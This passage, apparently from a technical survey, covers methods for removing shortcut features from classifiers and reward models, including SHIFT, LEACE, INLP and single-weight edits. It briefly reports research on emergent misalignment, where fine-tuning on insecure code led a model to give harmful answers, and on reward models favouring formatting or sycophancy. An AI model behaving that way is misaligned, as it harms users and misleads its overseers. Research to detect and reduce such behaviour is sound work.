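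Because the four groups are the same size, the first two columns imply that the original classifier correctly classified about 99% of male professors and female nurses but only about 25% of female professors and male nurses. After SHIFT and retraining, its worst-group accuracy was within three percentage points of that of a classifier trained on balanced data.

Retraining could easily have undone the edit. In Enouen and Galhotra's concept bottleneck, ordinary retraining made the model use the background again, even though some of the training images went against that shortcut. Here every training biography fit the gender shortcut, so any gender information left in the activations would have predicted the label perfectly. But the retrained classifier's predictions matched gender only 52.0% of the time, which suggests that the ablation left very little gender information that a linear classifier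 could easily use.

Marks and colleagues also tried to apply SHIFT to neurons, but gave up because almost none of them were interpretable. The 41.5% in the table therefore comes from neurons chosen using labels that SHIFT does not need. They ablated 55 neurons to match the number of features. Ablating more might have removed more of the gender signal, but would probably have weakened the profession signal too.

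### How much of the result depends on single words

A short biography indicates gender mostly through a few words, such as "she", "his" or "Ms". Experiments in 2025 showed that these words account for much of SHIFT's success. Ten of the 55 features are in the embedding layer, where the model looks up a vector for each word before any further processing, so these features can respond only to which word is present, not to its context.

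| Remedy | Correct profession | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SHIFT, all 55 features | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| Only the 10 embedding features | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Only the other 45 features | 84% | 58.5% |
| Gendered words deleted from the text before training | 93.7% | 89.2% |

Ablating the ten embedding features alone produced most of the benefit. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biased training texts worked even better, matching SHIFT with retraining. This method didn't require an autoencoder or anyone to judge features.

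The last row is not an entirely fair comparison, because that classifier used the model's first layer while SHIFT's used the fourth. On the fourth layer, deleting the gendered words gave 86.5% accuracy, slightly below SHIFT without retraining. But the task hardly needs a language model. With those words deleted, a classifier that used only a different model's word vectors reached 92.7%, higher than the 89% from training the same kind of classifier on balanced data.

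SHIFT does no better than simpler remedies on Bias in Bios. It may still be a good method, but this task is too easy to show it. Ablating features could have left enough traces of gender for the classifier to recover it, but the experiment showed that it did not.

If SHIFT worked here only because it amounted to deleting gendered words, it might fail on the same subtler cues that a word filter would miss. Removing only the other 45 features raised worst-group accuracy from 24.4% to 58.5%, which is weak evidence that SHIFT does more than delete gendered words. A better test would use a cue that no short list of words covers, such as product type in a sentiment classifier for product reviews.

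SHIFT has one advantage over a word filter: it can reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected, because it starts from whatever features the classifier uses. Deleting gendered words requires already knowing that gender is the shortcut. Bias in Bios doesn't test this advantage, because Marks and colleagues built the gender correlation into the data and so knew to look for it.

### The spurious correlation removal score

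Having people judge features is slow, so researchers who compare autoencoders use an automatic version of SHIFT. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the procedure, which comes from earlier work by Karvonen and colleagues. A classifier learns profession from biased biographies. A separate classifier learns to predict gender, and the procedure ablates the features that contribute most to its predictions, typically 20 of them. The score is the share of the lost accuracy that the ablation wins back:

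$$S = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

All three accuracies are for predicting profession on balanced data. $A_{\text{biased}}$ is the accuracy before the ablation, $A_{\text{ablated}}$ is the accuracy after it, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. A score of 0 means the ablation did not improve accuracy, and a score of 1 means it did as well as balanced training. In Marks and colleagues' experiment, SHIFT without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86, and ablating the 55 neurons would score 0.44.

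Automatic scores are far lower. Gadgil and colleagues compared one large autoencoder with two ways of combining eight smaller ones. Bagging trains the eight from different random starting weights and averages their reconstructions. Boosting trains them in sequence, each to reconstruct the error left by the previous ones.

| Professions | One large autoencoder | Bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
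| Professor and nurse | 0.047 | 0.021 | 0.066 |
| Architect and journalist | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| Surgeon and psychologist | 0.037 | 0.014 | 0.045 |
| Attorney and teacher | 0.021 | 0.003 | 0.029 |

With the accuracies from Marks and colleagues' experiment, the best of these scores would be a gain of about two percentage points. Both studies used Pythia-70M and compared professors with nurses, so the model and the task cannot explain the whole gap. Marks and colleagues removed more features and chose them by hand from many places in the network, including the embedding layer, while Gadgil and colleagues removed 20 features from a single layer.

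The poor scores for bagging point to another reason. Autoencoders trained from different starting weights often find overlapping features, so eight of them may contain several near-copies of the same gender feature. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that 20 ablations are then too few to remove them all. The same could happen within one autoencoder if it splits gender into many narrow features, and the classifier could then keep using the remaining ones.

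How an autoencoder is trained also matters. In *Aligned Training* (2026), Brzozowski and Chung point out that two autoencoders trained on the same data can learn quite different features. A person's judgements about one autoencoder may therefore be of little use for the next. They also point out that about 20% of the features in a standard autoencoder of 4,096 features never activate. Their remedy requires the direction that detects each feature and the direction that the feature adds back to have an inner product of 1. On the model Pythia-160M, this improved the removal score at every level of sparsity they tried. On the larger Gemma 2 2B, standard training was slightly better when few features were active at a time, and the new method was better when more were.

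The removal score is based on features chosen with gender labels, so it measures how cleanly an autoencoder isolates a known cue, not whether anyone could discover an unknown one. It also doesn't account for worst-group accuracy. In Marks and colleagues' experiment, the features that people chose and those chosen with balanced data would both score 0.86, although their worst-group accuracies were 76.0% and 62.9%, respectively.

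### Ablation in image models

Image backgrounds contain no equivalent of the pronouns that a filter can delete from a text. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) tested ablation on the part of CLIP that processes images. This network cuts an image into patches and passes them through twelve layers. At each layer, an autoencoder turned the 768 numbers describing each patch into 49,152 features.

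They selected the features that were more active, on average, on images with the spurious attribute than on images without it:

$$F = \big\{\, j : \text{mean of } f_j \text{ with the attribute} > \text{mean of } f_j \text{ without it} + \tau \,\big\}$$

The method requires a label for the attribute on every training image. It sets the chosen features to zero in one layer at a time and uses a validation set to pick the threshold $\tau$ under either a strict or a relaxed rule. The strict rule selects the threshold with the best overall and worst-group accuracy. The relaxed rule favours the worst group and allows accuracy in the other groups to fall by up to four points.

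| Dataset | Original CLIP | Strict rule | Relaxed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 77.8% | 81.1% | 86.7% |
| Waterbirds | 22.4% | 24.6% | 36.6% |

The figures are worst-group accuracies for the best layer. The CelebA task reverses the usual one, so CLIP has to recognise gender, with blond hair as the misleading cue. The CelebA test set has only 180 blond men, so if they are the worst group, the strict gain amounts to six photographs. A gain that small could be due to chance, because the best result was picked from twelve layers and several kinds of autoencoder. But worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose at every layer. Ablating CLIP's own neurons in the same way raised it by at most about one point on CelebA and not at all on Waterbirds.

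The best layers also differed between the datasets. For Waterbirds they were the third under the strict rule and the sixth under the relaxed one, and for CelebA the eighth to tenth. Joseph and colleagues suspect that a diffuse cue such as a background is easiest to separate early, before the network has mixed it with other features, and a local cue such as hair later.

Gains were larger for classifiers trained on the biased images themselves. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues put an autoencoder on the last layer before the label. They computed how strongly each feature correlated with the presence of the shortcut and set the top 1% of features to zero, without changing the classifier's weights. With only 25 labeled images from each group of Waterbirds, this raised a ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 67.9% to 83.3%,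 compared with 78.4% from retraining the last layer on the same images. On AlexNet, an older network, ablation raised worst-group accuracy from 20.2% to 41.2%, but retraining the last layer raised it further, to 58.4%.

The method still worked when all the labeled images came from one class. On the ResNet-50, 25 images of that class on land and 25 on water were enough to reach 81.8%. This makes sense because the correlation only requires images with and without the shortcut.

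For the ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, accuracy stayed roughly level until more than 70% of the features were turned off. Ahsan and colleagues take this as a sign that shortcut and core features separate cleanly. It also means that the number of features removed doesn't have to be exactly right. But a classifier that loses most of its features without harm probably had many that were inactive or redundant, so the plateau is weak evidence that any particular feature represents only the background.

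### Finding the features without bias labels

All of these image methods need someone to know the shortcut and label at least some images for it. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, try to find the shortcut from ordinary class labels and the classifier's own mistakes. Their method does not use a sparse autoencoder. For each class, they take patches from images that the classifier assigns to it and collect the activations in a matrix $A$. They then approximate this matrix as a product of two smaller ones with no negative entries:

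$$A \approx U W^{\top}, \qquad U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0$$

The columns of $W$ are the concepts, and $U$ records how much of each concept a patch contains. Because these amounts cannot be negative, each patch is a sum of parts. The Waterbirds experiments used ten concepts per class, far fewer than the tens of thousands of features in CLIP's autoencoders.

To find the suspicious concepts, they look at how the activations would have to change to correct a mistake. A small step against the gradient of the loss $L$ turns the activations $a$ of a misclassified image into

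$$a' = a - d\,\nabla_a L$$

where $d$ is the size of the step. Consider the class "landbird". A landbird that the classifier missed is usually one over water, and the correction tends to add forest. A waterbird that it wrongly called a landbird is usually one on land, and the correction tends to remove forest. The bird's own features should change less, since a landbird already has them and a waterbird never did. This reasoning can fail if a bird is partly hidden, because the missing evidence is then the bird itself.

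If $I_k(a)$ is 1 when concept $k$ is present and 0 when it is absent, the bias score of the concept is

$$S_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\,\underset{\text{missed}}{\text{mean}}\big(I_k(a') - I_k(a)\big) + \underset{\text{wrongly included}}{\text{mean}}\big(I_k(a) - I_k(a')\big)\Big]$$

A forest concept that the correction adds in 70% of missed landbirds and removes in 60% of wrongly included waterbirds would score 0.65. Vitry and colleagues treat every concept that scores above 0.55 as a bias. They subtract those concepts from each test image's activation vector, rescale the vector to its original length and leave the classifier unchanged. The table shows worst-group accuracy over ten runs. Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits whose colour matches the digit in 95% of training images.

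| Dataset | Original | Suspected concepts removed | Same number of random concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9 ± 1.5 | 63.8 ± 4.0 | 43.7 ± 8.5 |
| CelebA | 43.4 ± 2.5 | 53.8 ± 4.1 | 45.4 ± 17.9 |
| Colored MNIST | 31.2 ± 5.1 | 23.0 ± 12.5 | 11.1 ± 9.5 |

On Waterbirds, overall accuracy also rose, from 82.1% to 86.4%. An automatic image labeler described one of the suspected landbird concepts with words such as "bamboo", and one of the waterbird concepts with "wave" and "sea". Vitry and colleagues had used the known backgrounds of Waterbirds to check which scores were reliable before fixing the threshold. They kept the Waterbirds settings for CelebA, which makes it the fairer test of discovery. The gain on CelebA was smaller, at about ten points, and both results are well below those of methods that retrain with group labels.

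On the usual CelebA hair-colour task, the suspected concepts did not match the known shortcut, gender, well, and none had a correlation with it above 0.4. Several showed lips, eye make-up or foreheads, which may each carry a little information about gender. One suspected concept for the class "blond" consisted of patches of long blond hair. A person following SHIFT would probably have kept it, since the classifier is supposed to detect hair colour. Vitry and colleagues think it may represent hair length more than colour, but both occur in the same patches, and their method cannot separate them.

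On Colored MNIST, removing the suspected concepts lowered worst-group accuracy. Vitry and colleagues suggest that this removed information about the digit's shape along with the colour, which can happen when a cue and the core feature share a direction. On a network trained without the colour shortcut, the method still flagged one or two concepts on average, and removing them reduced worst-group accuracy from 88.3% to 82.4%.

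The method depends on classification errors. If every image available for checking has the usual background, the classifier makes few errors that could reveal its reliance on the background. SHIFT does not have this limitation, since it was applied with only examples of male professors and female nurses. However, it requires a person to decide which features are irrelevant.

### Reward models

Marks and colleagues had reward models in mind, a harder case than biographies. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second network that learns from human preferences to score answers. During training, good answers and answers that merely please the rater may receive the same scores, leaving no balanced data to separate the two. One possible solution would be to remove the unwanted features from the reward model.

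*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this for formatting. Reward models often prefer an answer with headings and bold type to a plain one, even when only the plain one is correct. Sun and colleagues had a language model write 500 pairs of answers that differed only in formatting. They chose the ten features that were most strongly and consistently more active on the formatted versions, and set them to zero whenever the reward model scored an answer. The table gives the average accuracy of six reward models on RM-Bench, which tests whether a model prefers the correct answer.

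| Pairs in which the better-formatted answer is | Original | Formatting features ablated |
|---|---|---|
| the correct one | 88.1% | 83.0% |
| neither (same formatting) | 74.2% | 73.1% |
| the wrong one | 46.2% | 53.5% |

The ablation made the models less dependent on formatting, with little loss in their judgement of content. But a model that ignored formatting should score about the same in the first and last rows, and the gap between them shrank only from about 42 points to 29. The models evidently still respond to formatting, or to something correlated with it.

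Features selected on one reward model did not transfer cleanly to others built on the same language model. Ablating them in one of those models raised accuracy from 33.9% to 62.3% when the wrong answer had the better formatting, but lowered it from 91.9% to 54.2% when the correct answer did. The model then did slightly better when the correct answer was the plainer one, and its average accuracy fell from 66.5% to 60.0%.

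Most of the formatting features were in the model's second to fourth layers, and one of them responded to the asterisks that mark bold type. As with gendered words, a text filter might do the same job, by stripping the formatting from both answers before the model scores them. Sun and colleagues also tested politeness, which would be harder to filter. Adding polite phrases to the wrong answers lowered one reward model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and ablating politeness features raised it to 66.0%.

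Ablation can harm a reward model's performance much more than this. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) suppresses features that become unusually active when a meaning-preserving rewording reverses the model's preference. For one model, this restored the right preference in 44.0% of such cases but lowered accuracy on a general benchmark from 83.0% to 59.6%. A learned score correction based on all the features kept benchmark accuracy at 83.0% but restored only 33.3% of the preferences.

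*BiasReducer* (2026) comes closer to addressing the biases that worry developers most. It trains chosen features of a similar autoencoder to represent an answer's length, confidence and sycophancy (its tendency to flatter or agree with the user). Here, as in Sun and colleagues' experiments, the researchers name the bias before they look for its features. In neither study does a person read through the features that a reward model already uses and reject the irrelevant ones, although that step could expose a bias nobody had thought of.

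## Erasing a concept's direction or weights

With a sparse autoencoder, someone has to choose which of thousands of features to turn off. A developer who already knows the shortcut and has labels for it on some examples can use those labels to find the direction in which the activations shift when the shortcut is present, then remove the activations' component along that direction. This method is more direct, but how well it works depends on whether the core feature has a separate direction.

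### Projecting out a direction

Let $x$ be the vector of activations that a network computes for an image. The first step is to train a probe, a linear classifier that predicts the spurious attribute from $x$. If the probe has the weight vector $w$, the edit subtracts the part of $x$ that lies along $w$:

$$x' = x - \frac{w^\top x}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

The probe's score for the new vector, $w^\top x'$, is zero for every image. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) calls this step nullspace projection.

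Suppose a bird classifier has only two activations. A waterbird adds (1, 0) to them and a landbird subtracts it. A water background adds (0.6, 0.8) and a land background subtracts it. The bird and background directions are not perpendicular, because the background also affects the first activation.

| Group | Activations | After projecting out (0, 1) | After projecting out (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
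| Waterbird on water | (1.6, 0.8) | (1.6, 0) | (0.64, −0.48) |
| Waterbird on land | (0.4, −0.8) | (0.4, 0) | (0.64, −0.48) |
| Landbird on water | (−0.4, 0.8) | (−0.4, 0) | (−0.64, 0.48) |
| Landbird on land | (−1.6, −0.8) | (−1.6, 0) | (−0.64, 0.48) |

The probe that separates water from land by the widest margin uses only the second activation, so $w = (0, 1)$. Projecting out this direction leaves the first activation, which still depends on the background. A cut-off of 1 on that activation identifies the background correctly in three of the four groups. A second round would remove the first activation too, and with it all information about the bird.

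Projecting out the background's own direction, (0.6, 0.8), takes only one round. But the bird's contribution lies partly along that direction, so its length falls from 1 to 0.8. If the two directions were closer to parallel, with a cosine of 0.95 instead of 0.6, it would fall to 0.31.

Real networks have hundreds of activations, and one round is often not enough to hide an attribute. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore train a new probe on the projected vectors, project again, and repeat until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common answer. They tested this method, called iterative nullspace projection (INLP), on vectors for 15,000 words with male or female associations and 7,500 neutral ones. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male from female words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%.

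INLP's many rounds may be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) projects out the difference between the two groups' average vectors. In the bird example, this is the direction (0.6, 0.8) if the backgrounds are balanced. One such projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the relations between other words less.

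### What LEACE guarantees

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derive the smallest edit that hides a concept from every linear classifier. For a yes-or-no concept it is

$$x' = x - \frac{c^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)}{c^\top \Sigma^{-1} c}\; c$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance matrix of the activations, and $c$ lists the covariance of each activation with the concept. The fraction estimates how much of the concept an image contains, and the formula subtracts that amount along $c$. In the bird example with balanced backgrounds, LEACE moves every waterbird to (1, 0) and every landbird to (−1, 0). The background disappears and the bird's signal keeps its full strength.

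After the edit, the average activation vector is the same for inputs with the concept as for inputs without it. Belrose and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when no linear classifier can predict the concept with a lower average loss than one that gives the same answer for every input. The result covers every convex loss, including the usual ones for training linear classifiers.

The guarantee applies only to the data used to fit the edit, and only to linear classifiers. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to four image networks and 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, with one attribute of each pair as the label and the other as the concept to erase. On new images, linear classifiers predicted the erased attribute with an average AUROC of 0.54 to 0.55, close to chance, but small nonlinear networks reached 0.86 to 0.90. The later layers of a deep network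 are also nonlinear, so erasing a concept early in the network may not hide it from them.

Retraining can also bring a bias back. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the last layer of BERT, a language model, on the Bias in Bios biographies. For each profession, they compared the shares of women and men that a classifier identified correctly. The typical gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they refitted the profession classifier on the erased vectors, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap widened to 0.158. Retraining reversed about two thirds of the reduction in bias, even though the edit was designed to hide gender from linear classifiers.

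### When the shortcut also predicts the label

In a biased dataset, information about the bird helps to predict the background, so a probe for the background may use the bird too. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this happens even when separate activations represent the core and spurious features and the spurious ones alone predict the attribute perfectly. A probe that maximises its margin still puts weight on the core features if they help to separate the examples closest to the boundary.

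They illustrate the damage with a classifier that predicts profession and ignores gender. Suppose the first activation represents profession and the second gender, but the gender probe has weights (0.6, 0.8), so it uses both. Removing the probe's direction moves two people with the same profession score but different genders from (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1) to (−0.16, 0.12) and (0.8, −0.6). The unchanged classifier now assigns them different professions. Only a single mixture of profession and gender remains, and no later step can separate the two.

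To test this on trained networks, Kumar and colleagues began with classifiers that did not rely on the concept, so a good method should have left them unchanged. In one task, the classifier had to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Whenever negation was correlated with the label, INLP eventually reduced accuracy to chance. On two tasks with tweets, it reduced accuracy to below 60%.

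Erasure can make a classifier depend on a feature it previously ignored, even with the common precaution of stopping when accuracy begins to fall. In an artificial task where sentence length agreed with the label 80% of the time, the classifier ignored length before the erasure. At the stopping point, changing the length shifted its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

Kumar and colleagues found similar problems with adversarial training, which trains a network so that a probe fails to predict the concept from its activations. It reduced reliance on negation without eliminating it, and made no significant difference on the other three tasks. The probe's accuracy is a poor measure of whether the concept has been removed, because if the label and the concept are correlated, even core features free of the concept predict it better than chance.

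LEACE doesn't train a probe, but the same correlation still tilts its direction $c$. The table uses the two-activation example again, now with 95% of each kind of bird on the matching background.

| Group | Share of training set | After LEACE | After LEACE within each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 47.5% | (0.1, 0) | (1.54, 0.72) |
| Waterbird on land | 2.5% | (1.9, 0) | (1.54, 0.72) |
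| Landbird on water | 2.5% | (−1.9, 0) | (−1.54, −0.72) |
| Landbird on land | 47.5% | (−0.1, 0) | (−1.54, −0.72) |

The average vector is now (0, 0) for both backgrounds, so the guarantee holds. But a cut-off at zero on the first activation still identifies the background correctly in 95% of images, because the guarantee is about average loss, not accuracy. The two large groups used to be far apart but now differ by only 0.2, so a little noise would make them hard to tell apart. Among waterbirds alone, the background is as easy to identify as before.

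He and colleagues prove that no edit can avoid this conflict. If the label and the attribute are correlated, hiding the attribute from linear classifiers across the whole dataset must either remove all linear information about the label or leave the attribute linearly visible among examples with the same label. Suppose a linear score separates waterbirds from landbirds by $d$ on either background. Then the average scores $m$ of landbirds on the two backgrounds must satisfy

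$$m_{\text{water}} - m_{\text{land}} = -\beta d$$

where $\beta$ is the share of waterbirds among water images minus their share among land images. In the example $\beta = 0.9$ and $d = 2$, so landbirds on water score 1.8 lower than landbirds on land. The edit has replaced the original bias with the opposite one.

Erasing an attribute lowers the label's AUROC more when the two are more strongly correlated. Among the most strongly correlated third of the CelebA pairs, comparisons between images that differed in the erased attribute accounted for a loss of 0.031 to 0.039 in the label's AUROC. On chest X-rays, where the correlation was stronger still, the total loss was much larger (from 0.907 to 0.731). The test images had the same skew as the training images, so the shortcut had helped on them too, and part of this loss comes from removing it.

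He and colleagues propose erasing the attribute within each class instead. In the example, this puts all waterbirds at one point and all landbirds at the opposite one, whatever the background. For the strongly correlated CelebA pairs, the method avoided about two thirds of that loss. Over all 85 pairs, most of them weakly correlated, the improvement did not pass the statistical test they had fixed in advance. The method needs labeled examples of every group, and nonlinear networks could still recover the attribute. Ravfogel and colleagues had used a similar idea in INLP, training each gender probe on people from a single profession.

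### Separating the bird from the background

In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) examined how much information about bird and background overlaps in real activations. They trained linear classifiers on the activations that a fixed, pre-trained ResNet-50 produces for the Waterbirds images.

| Input to the linear classifier | Worst-group accuracy |
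|---|---|
| All 2,048 neurons | 60.2 ± 1.8 |
| The 100 neurons that respond most to the bird rather than the background | 67.7 ± 1.3 |
| The "label" part of a linear autoencoder | 78.7 ± 0.3 |
| The 20 main directions within that part | 81.7 ± 1.1 |
| All neurons, trained on balanced backgrounds | 82.9 ± 3.9 |

Outlines of the birds had shown which neurons responded to which part of the image, but removing the background neurons helped only modestly. The autoencoder did better by rotating and stretching the activations into three parts. The first part had to predict the label, the second had to predict the background, and the third held whatever else was needed to reconstruct the original activations. Darbinyan and colleagues trained it on data resampled so that all four groups were equally common, which allowed the first two parts to be independent. Bird and background are therefore largely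 separable in this network, but separating them required a background label for every training image.

### Changing a single weight

Instead of editing activations, Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, change one weight per class in the last layer. They copy the trained network and retrain only the copy's last layer to predict the spurious feature, such as the background. They then rank the connections in that layer by their activations and gradients, and look for one that matters for the spurious feature and little else. In the original network, they replace the corresponding weight $w_j$ in the class's weight vector $w$ with

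$$w_j' = r\left(-\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2 - w_j^2 + 1}{w_j}\right) + (1 - r)\,w_j$$

At $r = 1$, the class's new decision boundary is perpendicular to the old one. Smaller values of $r$ tilt it less.

An edit to one weight can be large. If $w$ has length 1 and $w_j$ is 0.1, the full edit changes that weight to −19.9, and even $r = 0.13$, about the best value on Waterbirds, changes it to −2.5. The edit probably works more by adding a strong signal of the opposite sign than by deleting the background signal.

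Worst-group accuracy rose from 75.3% to 93.2% on Waterbirds, from 48.8% to 84.9% on CelebA, and from 62.1% to 78.3% on the milder version of MetaShift, where the test images show cats and dogs beside shelves. The Waterbirds result is slightly above the 91.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues' network reached when trained on balanced backgrounds.

The method uses some group information, although Hakemi and colleagues describe it as free of group labels. Retraining the copy for CelebA used gender labels for 202,599 portraits. To choose $r$, they increase it until average accuracy drops sharply or a different group becomes the worst, and checking the second condition requires images from known groups. On MetaShift, an edit that was too strong made cats the worst group instead of dogs.

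The edit also fails when the unwanted feature has no connection of its own. Hakemi and colleagues could erase every digit except 3 from a network that sorted digits into odd and even. They suspect that 3 shares nearly all its features with 8.

### Finding a direction in the change of weights

All these methods require someone to specify the shortcut first. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) try to find it in the weights. They study language models that pick up an unwanted trait when fine-tuned on a narrow task. For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may also start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions.

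Their argument is that an unwanted trait shared by every training example pushes the weights in the same direction each time, while the lessons of a varied task push in many directions. The largest single component of the total weight change $\Delta W$ should then be the trait. Its output and input directions, $u$ and $v$, are the top singular vectors of $\Delta W$. The method, GRASP, discards the first training run and starts again from the original model, removing that component from every gradient $g$:

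$$g' = g - (u^\top g\, v)\; u v^\top$$

Whatever the original model already represented along this direction stays in place. Only new reliance on it is blocked.

In a 32-billion-parameter model trained on insecure code, the share of misaligned answers to general questions fell from 59.1% to 0.0%. Many of the original misaligned answers were incoherent, and with incoherent answers excluded, the share fell from 4.0% to 0.0%. The model still wrote vulnerable code in 92.3% of test cases, compared with 93.9% after ordinary training. The effect was less durable with a direction found using labels. Misalignment was 1.0% after one pass through the data but 9.8% after two, apparently because the model had learned the trait along other directions.

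In another test, training on right-leaning financial advice from Reddit raised the probability of right-leaning answers on other political topics from 0.336 to 0.473. With GRASP, it rose only to 0.397.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose tasks that fit their assumptions, and proved that the method finds the trait only if the trait affects the weights much more strongly than the task does. A two-class problem such as Waterbirds looks less suitable, because its task is simple enough that the largest component of the weight change could represent the bird, or a mixture of bird and background. Someone would still have to inspect the direction before removing it.

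### Shortcuts in text classifiers

A developer can also search for shortcuts in the training text and then check whether the model relies on them. In *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), a language model proposes surface patterns, each with a short program that tests whether a text contains it. The method uses statistical tests to select the patterns that predict a label. It then edits each selected pattern out of real examples while preserving their meaning, and measures whether the classifier's prediction changes.

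This last check ruled out some of the patterns. Of ten patterns in a dataset of sentence pairs, BERT relied on nine and a related model, RoBERTa, on six. One pattern multiplied the odds of its label by ten, but neither model relied on it. On film reviews, the method confirmed no shortcuts, because the patterns it found were words of praise or blame, which are what the task is about.

On the sentence pairs, erasing the confirmed directions with LEACE lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary test data by about 15 percentage points. Erasure helped on CivilComments, where a classifier must detect toxic comments without relying on mentions of groups such as religions. It raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 65.4% for BERT and from 55.7% to 64.6% for RoBERTa. Using the same patterns to balance training examples, then retraining only the last layer on them, worked better, raising worst-group accuracy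 to 71.8% for BERT and 72.1% for RoBERTa.

### Shortcuts across layers

Most of these edits act at one place in the network. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, tested whether shortcuts are located in one place. They divided each of four kinds of image network into six blocks and trained pairs of networks side by side, one on clean images and one on biased images. The paired networks shared some blocks, so a network could combine early blocks trained on clean data with later blocks trained on biased data, or the reverse.

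When nearly every background in the Waterbirds training set matched the bird, a ResNet-18 misclassified 18.2% of balanced test images, compared with 2.1% after training on clean images. The table divides this extra error among the network's blocks in two ways. "Encoding" starts with every block learning from biased images and switches the blocks to clean images one at a time, from first to last. Each block's share is the part of the extra error that disappears when it switches. "Forgetting" starts with every block learning from clean images and switches them to biased images in the same order, so each block's share is the part that appears.

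| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Block 6 (last layer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding the shortcut | 6.7% | 11.7% | 18.9% | 27.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| Forgetting the core feature | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 28.6% | 67.0% |

In every network, more than one block contributed to the shortcut. The earlier blocks did so mostly by encoding the spurious feature, and the later ones by losing the core feature.

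The second row suggests a limit on what an edit at the last layer can fix. Even when that layer learned from clean images, a third of the extra error (about five percentage points) remained because the earlier blocks had already lost information about the bird. Erasing a direction just before the last layer cannot restore that information. Hakemi and colleagues' success with single weights is compatible with this, since 5% of the birds in their training set had the wrong background, compared with well under 1% here.

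If the edit is made at an earlier layer, later layers can instead rebuild the shortcut from nonlinear traces or, if training continues, learn it again. The right layer also varies. In a vision transformer, the second and third blocks contributed most to encoding a small watermark, while the fifth contributed most to encoding gender in CelebA. Joseph and colleagues' autoencoder ablations also worked best at different depths for different cues. Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that layer-by-layer remedies must suit the dataset and network.

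Belrose and colleagues' concept scrubbing applies LEACE at every layer, so there is no need to choose one. It fits the edits in layer order because each one changes the activations that reach the next layer. The researchers used it to erase part-of-speech information from language models. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, whereas erasing random directions left it at 0.69. They did not test the method on a shortcut. They suggest applying the edits during training, but leave open whether gradient descent would circumvent them by encoding the concept nonlinearly.

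## Penalising explanations during training

A developer can penalise a network during training for relying on parts of the input that should not matter, instead of erasing a direction after training. The penalty is a term in the training loss that grows with this reliance. It requires an attribution, a score for how much each part of an input contributed to the output. Computing the attribution must take little enough compute to be practical at every training step.

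### The "right for the right reasons" loss

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use the gradient of the output with respect to the input, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. A person marks the irrelevant pixels in a mask $A$, where $A_{nd}=1$ means that pixel $d$ of image $n$ should not matter. Training then minimises

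$$-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

Here $y_{nk}$ is 1 if image $n$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability. The first term is the usual loss and the last is a common penalty on large weights. The middle term is small when slight changes to the marked pixels barely affect the prediction. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink gradients in irrelevant regions rather than enlarge them in relevant ones, because even a good model has small gradients on images far from its decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradients should be.

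The logarithm matters more than it may seem. With two classes, let $p$ be the probability of the first class and $z$ the difference between the two class scores. Then

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_d} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_d}, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial x_d}\sum_k \log \hat y_k = (1-2p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_d}$$

At $p = 0.999$ the first factor is 0.001 and the second is −0.998. A penalty on the probability would therefore have almost no effect on images the model classifies confidently, and in a biased dataset these are mostly the images that fit the shortcut. Ross and colleagues found that the logarithmic version worked best in practice.

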